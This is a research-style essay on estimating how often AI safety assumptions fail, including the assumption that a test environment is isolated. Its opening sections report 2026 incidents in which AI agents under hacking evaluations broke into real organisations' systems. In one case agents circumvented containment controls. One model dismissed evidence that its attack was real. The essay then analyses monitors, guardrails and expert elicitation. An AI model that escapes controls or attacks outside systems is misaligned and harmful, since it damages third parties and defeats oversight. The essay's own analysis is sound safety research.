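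## AI test environments in 2026 that were wrongly assumed to be isolated

A hazard that everybody has listed can still cause an accident if people wrongly believe they have excluded it. This happened in 2026 to several companies testing how well AI agents can hack. They believed the tests were cut off from the internet, but the agents broke into the systems of real organisations.

As far as anyone has reported, none of these test environments had a formal proof. But Dalrymple and colleagues list isolation between the users of a data centre as part of a possible world model, and the developers of these environments made the same kind of assumption. A proof would have been easy to produce, because in a world model with no outside connection, no action can harm an outside system and every policy passes. It would have given no protection, because the assumption of isolation was false.

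### What the developers assumed

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests built by a contractor, Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models had to find a piece of information hidden on a simulated network and were told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. Anthropic began to review its records on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced a different breach, and identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

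The review was also incomplete. In August, while assembling records for METR to examine, Anthropic found more transcripts of tests that had been given internet access by mistake. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which the company described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Three other developers had relied on the same contractor, Irregular. OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular had told it on July 29 about a breach in tests that were meant to be isolated. Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access (Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three outside systems in May. Irregular attributed this to the same issue and said it had notified all affected developers in late July (Business Standard,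 *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). Google had not thought it needed to tell the public (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026).

The breach that OpenAI announced on July 21 involved a different mistaken assumption, that the test environment's controls would hold against the particular agents being tested. OpenAI was running these tests itself, in an environment with no direct connection to the internet and with controls designed to keep the models offline. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models circumvented the controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face's security team detected the activity independently, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents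 expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

The UK AI Security Institute also reported 19 events in which agents went beyond what it had authorised, but it had deliberately given them internet access. The failure was in the agents' conduct, since the test environment was set up as intended. A verifier is supposed to catch such failures, but not a connection missing from the world model.

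The instructions in Irregular's tests also gave the models the false assumption. According to Anthropic, one model, Mythos 5, reasoned early on that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then dismissed that possibility, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. The monitoring that Dalrymple and colleagues plan could fail in the same way if the monitor starts from the same false assumption and dismisses evidence against it.

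### A panel that could have met in December 2025

In their accounts of Irregular's tests, Anthropic and OpenAI do not mention anyone estimating beforehand how likely the isolation was to fail. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the contractor Irregular, does not mention such an estimate either. Its only figure, that incidents occurred in "fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations", dates from after the incidents.

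Suppose an analyst had convened a panel in December 2025, before the earliest known incident, with engineers from a developer and from the contractor and some outside specialists in network security. "Is the environment isolated?" would have been too ambiguous, because "isolated" might mean no connection at all or only approved ones. The analyst could have asked this instead:

"Of the next 100 test environments that the contractor describes as having no internet access, how many will let the agent's machine open a public website?"

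An inspector could find the answer by trying to connect out of the environment. The experts would not have to predict what an agent would do with the connection, because the connection is already a world-model error. Asking about environments instead of runs also makes sense, since a wrong setting is usually there from the first run and so belongs in q, not ε.

Three seed questions would have been plausible:

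| Seed question | How the analyst would find the answer |
|---|---|
| In how many of the contractor's last 40 environments did the network settings differ from the written specification? | Inspect the settings |
| How many of the fictional company names in those environments matched a real web domain? | Look up each name |
| In how many of 500 past runs, chosen at random, did the agent receive a reply from a public website? | Read the transcripts |

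An expert who answered these questions well, correctly expecting three of the 40 environments to differ from their specifications, would have known that such mistakes are fairly common but not where the next one was. The panel might still have given a median of one environment in 100 for the target question, which would have been high enough to justify testing every connection before the first run.

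The analyst had a better chance of discovering the error while looking up the true answers. Anthropic says that careful checks of internet access before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. But each of the three lookups could have missed it. If the two companies had misunderstood each other about the specification, the settings might still have matched it exactly. Irregular usually checks that its fictional names don't belong to real companies or websites, but it missed a little-known domain with the same name as a target. Someone can also register a matching domain after the check.

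Reading a sample of transcripts would probably have failed as well. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, and six of them included a break-in. A random sample of 500 would have had about a 2% chance of containing any of the six, and a 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000 transcripts. Agents may have contacted real websites harmlessly in more runs than that, but Anthropic has not published the number.

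Writing the target question might have helped more than any of the seed questions. The fault arose from a misunderstanding between the two companies, and the analyst would have had to ask both of them what "no internet access" meant and who was responsible for checking it. The companies could have had that conversation without a panel. They could also have tried to open a website from inside the environment, which takes minutes and would have been more informative than a probability. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup and assumptions with its customers.

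The case for elicitation is stronger with the Hugging Face breach, because an ordinary connection test would have failed, seeming to confirm the isolation. The uncertain quantity was how often an agent would get round controls that stop everything else. A good seed question would have been "In how many of last month's internal test runs did an agent get round a restriction?" OpenAI had material for an answer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. CyberScoop's article *OpenAI* dates the emergence of the behaviour to May, more than two months before the breach. An analyst who read the records in June might have found those signs, if they recognised them. Again, the answer to the seed question would have been more useful than the experts' scores on it.

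### Failures without a number of trials

Isolation has failed several times, but analysts cannot yet calculate a failure rate to use instead of expert judgment, because nobody has published a complete count of either the failures or the trials.

The six break-ins occurred in 141,006 runs, a rate of one in 23,500, but that total includes every run in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic does not say how many of those runs took place in misconfigured environments. The break-in rate among runs with an open connection would be 0.6% if there were 1,000 of them and 0.006% if there were 100,000. The panel would have estimated something different, the probability that an environment is misconfigured. Calculating that requires knowing how many environments Irregular had built and how many of them were open. Without those numbers, nobody outside the company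 could score the panel's answers to the target question, even today.

After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The resulting rate, about one incident in 120 million transcripts, means very little because the wider set includes subagent logs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. These extra transcripts make the rate look far safer, so a developer who wanted a small ε could get one by choosing the larger denominator.

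The rule that N trials without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/N on the failure rate would also have misled an analyst, because it works only if someone would have noticed the failures. Before the review in July, nobody had noticed a break-in in any of the 141,006 runs, so the rule would have put the rate below one in 47,000 with 95% confidence. The true rate in those runs was twice that limit.

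Irregular put the rate of incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 simulations but did not give the counts behind that figure. Even if the figure is accurate, it is not very reassuring, because testing a model before release typically takes at least thousands of simulations. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000 and the simulations were independent, the chance of at least one incident in 5,000 simulations would be 39%.

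The number of failures is probably also too low. In early August, a spokesperson for Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public six weeks later. Gregory Allen, a former official at the US Defense Department's AI centre, pointed out that Anthropic found its break-ins because it had started looking, and said that nobody knows how widespread such hacking is (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*).

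SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* advises clients to ask whether an evaluator who discovers a wrong setting months later could tell them which of their runs it affected. An evaluator who kept the settings of every run could answer that, and could also count all the trials run in a faulty environment, including those without incident. Irregular's unpublished totals would make good seed questions for a future panel.

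### One contractor and four developers

Accounts differ on how many failures there were. Irregular wrote that the developers' disclosures concerned one underlying issue from a single test scenario and were "not materially separate incidents". Anthropic had described three incidents in three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident", as quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*.

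How to count these cases depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. The cases at the four developers count as one failure, or perhaps a few, in an estimate of how often a contractor misconfigures an environment. Each run gives some evidence about how often an agent with an open connection attacks a real system, though the tenth run of a scenario adds less than the first.

Treating the four developers' failures as independent would badly exaggerate the evidence. If an analyst is trying to determine whether contractors' environments are faulty 1% or 10% of the time, four independent failures would favour the higher figure by 10,000 to one, while a single fault shared by four developers would favour it by only ten to one.

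Wrongly assuming that developers' failures are independent makes an estimate of the probability that they will all fail too low. If each of four developers has a 1% chance of relying on a faulty environment and the chances are independent, the probability that all four do so is one in 100 million. If all four use the same environment, the probability is 1%. Reliability engineers call failures with a shared source common-cause failures. In a simple model, a fraction β of each developer's failure probability p comes from causes that affect everyone, so the probability that all four fail is at least βp. If p is 1% and β is 10%, that is at least one in 1,000, which is 100,000 times the figure for independent failures.

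An analyst could ask experts about β much as the ice-sheet team asked about extremes: "If one developer's test environment turns out to be open, what is the probability that a second developer's is open too?" The answer depends largely on which contractors, cloud providers and software the developers share. Much of this is on record, so the experts would need to see the supplier lists before answering.

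Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that because the incidents shared a cause, they were largely about managing a supplier, although they had seemed to be about what AI models can do. This seems right for Irregular's tests, but it does not explain the Hugging Face breach, which happened in OpenAI's own environment. The two cases were connected in another way, since Anthropic looked for break-ins only because OpenAI had announced one. Disclosures rose suddenly in the summer of 2026, although the earliest known case dates from January.

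## Proposals that ask experts for less than a single probability

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence an expert has for it. Suppose two engineers each put the chance that a contractor's test environment is open to the internet at 1%. One has inspected hundreds of the contractor's environments, and the other has only read the contractor's description of this one. Several proposals try to avoid this problem by asking experts for something weaker than a single probability, or by making the result depend less on their answers.

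### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn (2026) recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers need not add up to one. Belief in an event is the weight of the evidence for it, plausibility is one minus the weight of the evidence against it, and ignorance is the gap between the two.

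Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because you know that one side has a star. The plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. If you had to name a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

For a world model, each expert can divide a total weight of one among "the model will fail this year", "the model will hold all year" and "I don't know". Suppose Ada, one of the two experts on the warehouse robot, answers 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40. Her belief in a failure is 10%, and its plausibility, which also counts the "I don't know" weight, is 50%. Ben answers 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08, so his belief in a failure is 2% and its plausibility is 10%.

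To combine them, the analyst pairs each of Ada's answers with each of Ben's and multiplies the weights. A pair counts towards failure if both experts say "fail", or if one says "fail" and the other "I don't know":

0.10 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.018.

In the same way, "hold" gets 0.85 and "I don't know" gets 0.032. The remaining 0.10 is conflict, which comes from the pairs in which one expert says "fail" and the other says "hold". Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule adds it to "I don't know". Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of their weights for each answer and rescales the results so they add up to one.

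| Method | Belief in failure | Plausibility of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| Yager's rule | 1.8% | 15% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 5.0% | 25% |

The upper figure, which a safety case needs, varies more than fourfold with the analyst's choice of method. Dempster's rule gives a lower plausibility than either expert did, because it counts their confidence twice. Ada and Ben have probably read the same design documents, so pooling seems the better choice.

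The main advantage of this approach is that an expert who suspects the list of hazards is incomplete can put weight on "I don't know" without guessing how dangerous the omissions are. The extra questions can also show what a disagreement is about. Lohn cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. He shows that both groups could have had the same belief in extinction, 0.05%, if the sceptics thought they had strong evidence against it and the concerned group thought they had almost no evidence either way. Judging by the groups' arguments, he thinks their beliefs probably differed too.

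The answers are harder to score than ordinary probabilities. An expert who puts all the weight on "I don't know" gives a range from 0 to 100%, which can never be wrong. An analyst could still test part of the answer, because at least 90% of the statements that an expert gives 90% belief should turn out to be true. Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, which experts have more practice estimating, and says his main aim is to communicate risk better.

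He also lets the analyst discount an expert who seems unreliable. If the analyst considers Ben only 30% reliable, the weights on "fail" and "hold" shrink to 30% of what he gave, and the plausibility of failure rises from 10% to 73%. Calibration scores can't supply this reliability figure because they are p-values, and Ada's score of 0.83 doesn't mean that she is right 83% of the time. Someone therefore has to judge the evidence, how reliable each expert is and how much their evidence overlaps. To bring the plausibility of failure down to one in a million, the experts would need a belief of 99.9999% that the model will hold, which no panel could check.

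### One belief and the worst case

Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one statement from an expert, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this limit". Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and others developed it for safety-critical software such as nuclear protection systems. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended it to self-driving cars.

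In ordinary Bayesian inference, the assessor starts with a complete prior distribution for the unknown failure rate and updates it with test results. When a test produces few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of that distribution, which people often choose for mathematical convenience. The conservative method uses the lowest confidence given by any prior distribution that fits the assessor's one statement.

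Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is at most g, the engineers' goal. Let p be the higher rate that the assessor wants to claim as an upper limit. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least

θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The worst prior puts probability θ on g, the highest failure rate that meets the goal, because a failure-free record supports that rate less than any lower one. It puts the rest just above p, where the claim is false but a long failure-free record is still as likely as possible.

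In their main example, Zhao and colleagues ask how many miles self-driving cars must drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as American drivers. Those drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The RAND Corporation calculated 275 million miles without using any prior belief. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million.

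The same formula applies to the claim that the warehouse robot's world model fails in at most one shift in a million. Suppose the engineers' goal is one in 100 million and a hundred robots work three shifts a day:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free shifts needed for 95% confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 million | 47 years |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 27 years |
| 90% | 750,000 | 7 years |
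| 95% | none | none |

In the last row, the assessor's belief already implies the claim, so the trial contributes nothing. The method is conservative about everything the assessor leaves unstated, but it assumes the one stated belief is justified. If the assessor says 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%, the method gives 95% confidence after 750,000 failure-free shifts when only 68% is justified. No trial, however long, can support a claimed limit below g, because the assessor has not said how far below g the rate might be.

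An analyst could test an expert's use of 90% more easily than a probability of one in a million, by counting how often the expert's 90% statements are true. But the statement here is about a rate of one in 100 million, and nobody knows which earlier systems achieved that. A more testable statement is that the world model has no relevant flaw at all, which experts would make with confidence 1 − q. Strigini and Povyakalo studied the equivalent belief about software, that it is free of faults. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive a general result that covers this case. If an assessor is 90% confident that there is no flaw, and k shifts then pass without a failure, the chance of another m shifts without one is at least the smallest value of

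[0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)^(k+m)] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − x)^k]

for any failure rate x between 0 and 1. If the next period is as long as the trial, the minimum is 97.4%. It is 92.7% for a period ten times as long and 90.5% for one a hundred times as long, close to the 90% that the assessor believed before the trial. A short failure-free record therefore adds useful confidence about the near future but very little about the distant future. Bishop and colleagues use this kind of result for "confidence bootstrapping", in which an operator expands the use of a system in stages as its safe record grows.

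If the robot fails once, the guaranteed chance falls to zero and stays there, however many successful shifts follow. The failure shows that there is a flaw, and because the assessor has not said how bad a flaw might be, the calculation must allow for a robot that is almost certain to fail on its next shift. Salako and Muhammad reject the complaint that this is too conservative, because the result reflects how little the assessor claimed to know. An assessor who wants the guaranteed chance to be able to rise again after a failure has to state more beliefs in advance, such as how likely the failure rate is to lie in some middle range.

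These results also assume that trials are independent and equally likely to fail. Salako and Muhammad cite work in which small departures from these assumptions had a significant effect. Changes to a warehouse's shelving or staff could cause large departures.

A person still has to supply the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that machine learning rules out most established ways of gaining such assurance. A safety proof would restore some of that assurance, but only within the world model. Zhao and colleagues say that how to support strong enough prior beliefs "remains an unsolved problem".

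The method may be more useful for individual assumptions than for a whole world model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies it to one number in a formal model of a robot, the probability of a catastrophic failure once the robot is in an unsafe state. The assessor might be 90% confident that this probability is below 0.001. The analyst combines that belief with the failure-free record and gives the verifier the worst value consistent with both. A few thousand trials can also check a rate of one in a thousand.

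### The most cautious theory that remains plausible

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar caution to rival theories about the world. Its guardrail blocks a proposed action if any theory that is still plausible given the data predicts a probability of harm above a threshold.

Each theory i on the list has a prior probability P(i), which the guardrail updates as observations arrive. It then ranks the theories by their updated probabilities. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Let i\* be the true theory. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

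α < δP(i\*),

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest probability predicted by the theories the guardrail keeps. This holds at every time and for every action, and the observations need not be independent.

The proof works because data produced by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that the true theory's probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If it starts at 1%, for example, the chance that it ever drops below 0.05% is at most 5%. A guardrail with α just under 0.05% therefore has at least a 95% chance of never discarding the true theory.

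Suppose the robot is about to cross an aisle and there are three theories about the warehouse:

| Theory | Prior | Updated probability | Chance of harm from crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensors see everyone | 90% | 98% | 0.001% |
| Racks sometimes hide people | 9% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The new floor often blinds the sensors | 1% | 0.1% | 20% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the updated probabilities, is about 0.02%. With α at 0.04%, the guardrail keeps the third theory and uses its 20% chance of harm. If the threshold is 1%, the robot waits, although a guardrail that used the average would let it cross.

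This caution could have prevented break-ins in Irregular's tests, where Mythos 5 considered the possibility that the internet was real and then dismissed it. A guardrail that assigned this theory a probability of only 1% would still have kept it under consideration, and would have blocked the attack because harm was almost certain if the theory was true.

The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, that the guardrail can calculate the updated probabilities exactly, and that every theory gives a probability for a clearly defined harm. Choosing α also requires a lower limit on P(i\*), the prior probability of the true theory, which someone has to supply without knowing which theory is true. If that limit is one in a million and δ is 5%, α must be below five in 100 million. The guardrail then has to keep many far-fetched theories, some of which predict harm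 from almost any action.

Bengio and colleagues tested the effect of α in 10,000 simulated runs of a gambling machine that explodes if a reward is too high. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With a large α, the machine often exploded. In this experiment, the true theory was always on the list because the list contained all 1,024 possible reward patterns.

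No engineer could list every possible theory of a warehouse. If the true theory is not on the list, more data may not help, as Bengio and colleagues show with a coin. One theory puts the probability of heads at, say, 70% and the other at 30%, but the coin is fair. After 100 tosses, there is about a 48% chance that the data will favour one false theory over the other by more than 800 to one. With further tosses, the favoured theory keeps changing for ever. If neither theory predicts a harm that the real process can cause, no choice of α will make the calculation account for that harm.

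The analyst still needs r, the probability that no listed model holds. The bound is valid with an overall probability of at least (1 − r)(1 − δ), which is about 90% if r and δ are both 5%. A longer list can reduce r, but it spreads the prior more thinly, so α has to be smaller and the guardrail blocks more actions. A list of all computer programs would omit very little, but a theory that takes a 1,000-bit program to express would have a prior probability of roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. A guardrail that had to keep such theories would probably block everything.

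Bengio and colleagues describe the need for one complete, correct theory as an open problem. They suggest using partial explanations instead, much as people facing a risky decision tell themselves cautious stories about what could go wrong. Engineers would find partial explanations easier to write than complete theories, but they would still have to think of the right ones.

### Short horizons and backup controllers

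A monitor can sometimes react to an error that nobody listed. Suppose the verifier proves that the robot is safe for only the next two seconds, which is long enough to brake to a stop, and repeats the proof ten times a second with new sensor readings. If a reading falls outside the predicted set, or the verifier can't find a new proof in time, a simple backup controller applies the brakes.

The short horizon limits how far errors can accumulate. If the model's probabilities are wrong by at most 0.1 percentage points at each step, its predictions for the next two seconds are wrong by at most 2 points. Over a minute, the error could reach 60 points. The benefit of a shorter horizon comes from detecting the error and stopping before it does harm, since shortening the horizon does not make world-model errors rarer.

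Let d be the probability that the monitor misses an error or reacts too late, and b the probability that the backup fails after a timely warning. The chance per step of an error without effective protection is then at most

ε × [d + (1 − d)b].

With ε at one in a million, d at 1% and b at 0.1%, a million steps are free of such errors with a probability of about 98.9%, compared with 37% for no errors of any kind. Engineers can also test a d of 1%, because about 300 staged errors without a miss would support it, but someone has to judge how well those represent real errors. In a warehouse or a computer network, the protection could fail in several ways:

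| Error | Why the protection fails |
|---|---|
| Dirt on a lens hides a person from the controller and the monitor | No reading contradicts the model |
| Someone falls from a ladder just in front of the robot | The monitor reacts, but the robot can't stop in time |
| Oil spills on the floor | The backup controller's brakes need the same grip |
| A software agent deletes files on an outside system | Stopping the agent doesn't restore the files |

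The first and third cases are common-cause failures, so multiplying ε by a d or b measured in other conditions underestimates the risk. The fourth case limits the use of backups for AI agents in general. A warehouse robot can usually stop safely, but an agent with access to other people's computers may do irreversible damage in a single step.

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes another case, a delivery robot that learned its world model mainly in one corridor of a warehouse. The robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts to be safe, but forklifts, which it has never seen, use that route. A monitor might not detect a problem until a forklift appeared. Delgrange proposes that the robot estimate its model's error separately for each part of the warehouse, plan less far ahead where the error is large, and treat the shortcut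 as uncertified. He has not tested this, and he notes that current estimates of this kind of error often assume that the robot has explored everywhere or that its data will keep the same distribution. A person must still decide how much experience of a route is enough.

### Seed questions from monitor logs

Monitors also produce the kind of data that expert panels on world models have lacked. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains how to turn a self-driving car's log into a record of its monitor's mistakes. For each decision, the car stores the sensor data, the driving conditions, the software version and whether the monitor intervened. An analyst later works out whether it should have intervened. This is usually clear from what happened next if the monitor let the car continue, but if it braked,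 the analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually by simulation.

In their invented log, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, with two false alarms and two missed alarms. An analyst could use a real log of this kind to ask the robot panel questions such as these:

- How many of the next 50,000 monitor decisions on the night shift will be missed alarms?
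- In how many of the last 200 emergency stops would the robot have hit something if it had continued?

These questions concern the same robot and errors close to those that ε describes. The robot makes ten decisions a second, which amounts to 50,000 in 83 minutes and three million in about three and a half days. If those decisions were independent, they might be enough to test for error rates near one in a million. But consecutive decisions usually concern the same people on the same floor, so thousands of them may provide little more evidence than one. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that treating decisions as independent is at best an approximation.

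The answers may also be wrong. The second question depends on a simulation, which is itself a world model. If the simulation leaves out forklifts, the analyst will give the best scores to experts who leave them out too. For the first question, the analyst can count a missed alarm only if something else reveals it, such as an overhead camera or an accident report. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar difficulty, in which a theory about when harm occurs and a theory about when harm is recorded predict the same data as long as the recording works.

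It is also important to log what kind of mistake the monitor made. Salako and Muhammad compare two assessors who use conservative Bayesian inference and have stated only their confidence in the monitor and a minimum total error rate. The monitor then fails once after a long successful record. The assessor who knows only that it failed can regain 95% confidence after enough further successes, but the one who knows it was a false alarm never can, because their stated beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor makes only the other kind of mistake. A vaguer log thus supports a more favourable claim about the same monitor. To avoid losing all confidence, the better-informed assessor would have had to state beforehand a minimum rate, above zero, at which even a good monitor makes each kind of mistake.
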